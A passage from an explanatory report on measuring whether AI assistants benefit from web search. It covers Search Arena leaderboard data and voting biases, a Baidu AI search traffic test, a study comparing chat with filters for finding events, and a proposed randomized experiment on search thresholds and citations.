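Search Arena has grown since the first study. By 26 March 2026, its search leaderboard had 335,858 votes on 23 models, according to Arena (2026), the organization that runs the site. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) lists newer models added in October, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. But the leaderboard compares models with built-in search only against one another, so its votes don't measure what search adds. Detecting a 47% share in a repeat of the general chat test would take about 4,000 comparisons, a little over 1% of the leaderboard's vote count.

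The leaderboard's scores also partly reflect style. In August 2025 Arena found that response style affects votes differently in search than in ordinary chat. While it studied the difference, it switched the search leaderboard to the standard Bradley-Terry model, which does not adjust for length or citations. In May 2026 Arena added corrections for two other biases in some of its votes, toward the answer on the left and toward models from the same organization as the model that answered earlier in the conversation.

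No published field experiment appears to have varied how readily an assistant searches and compared users' ratings. One of the closest, reported in *Towards AI Search Paradigm* (2025), compared a new AI search system with the older one on 1% of the traffic of Baidu, the Chinese search engine. The new system raised the number of daily active users by 1.85%, and people reworded their queries 1.45% less often. Because Baidu replaced the whole system, the test cannot isolate the effect of searching more or less often.

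*Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search* (2026) randomly assigned people to look for live events with a chat interface, a set of filters or both. People with chat alone valued the event they chose less than people with both did, and they tended to be less satisfied. The experiment varied how people searched, so it doesn't directly show how often an assistant's model should search.

In a simple, direct experiment, a developer could keep the model fixed, randomly assign users to different thresholds for starting a search, and compare their ratings. Showing citations to only half of each group would separate the effect of the links from the effect of the search. The developer would also need to check a sample of answers for correctness and record the cost and delay of each search, because voters on a free website don't pay for the extra searches behind an answer they like.
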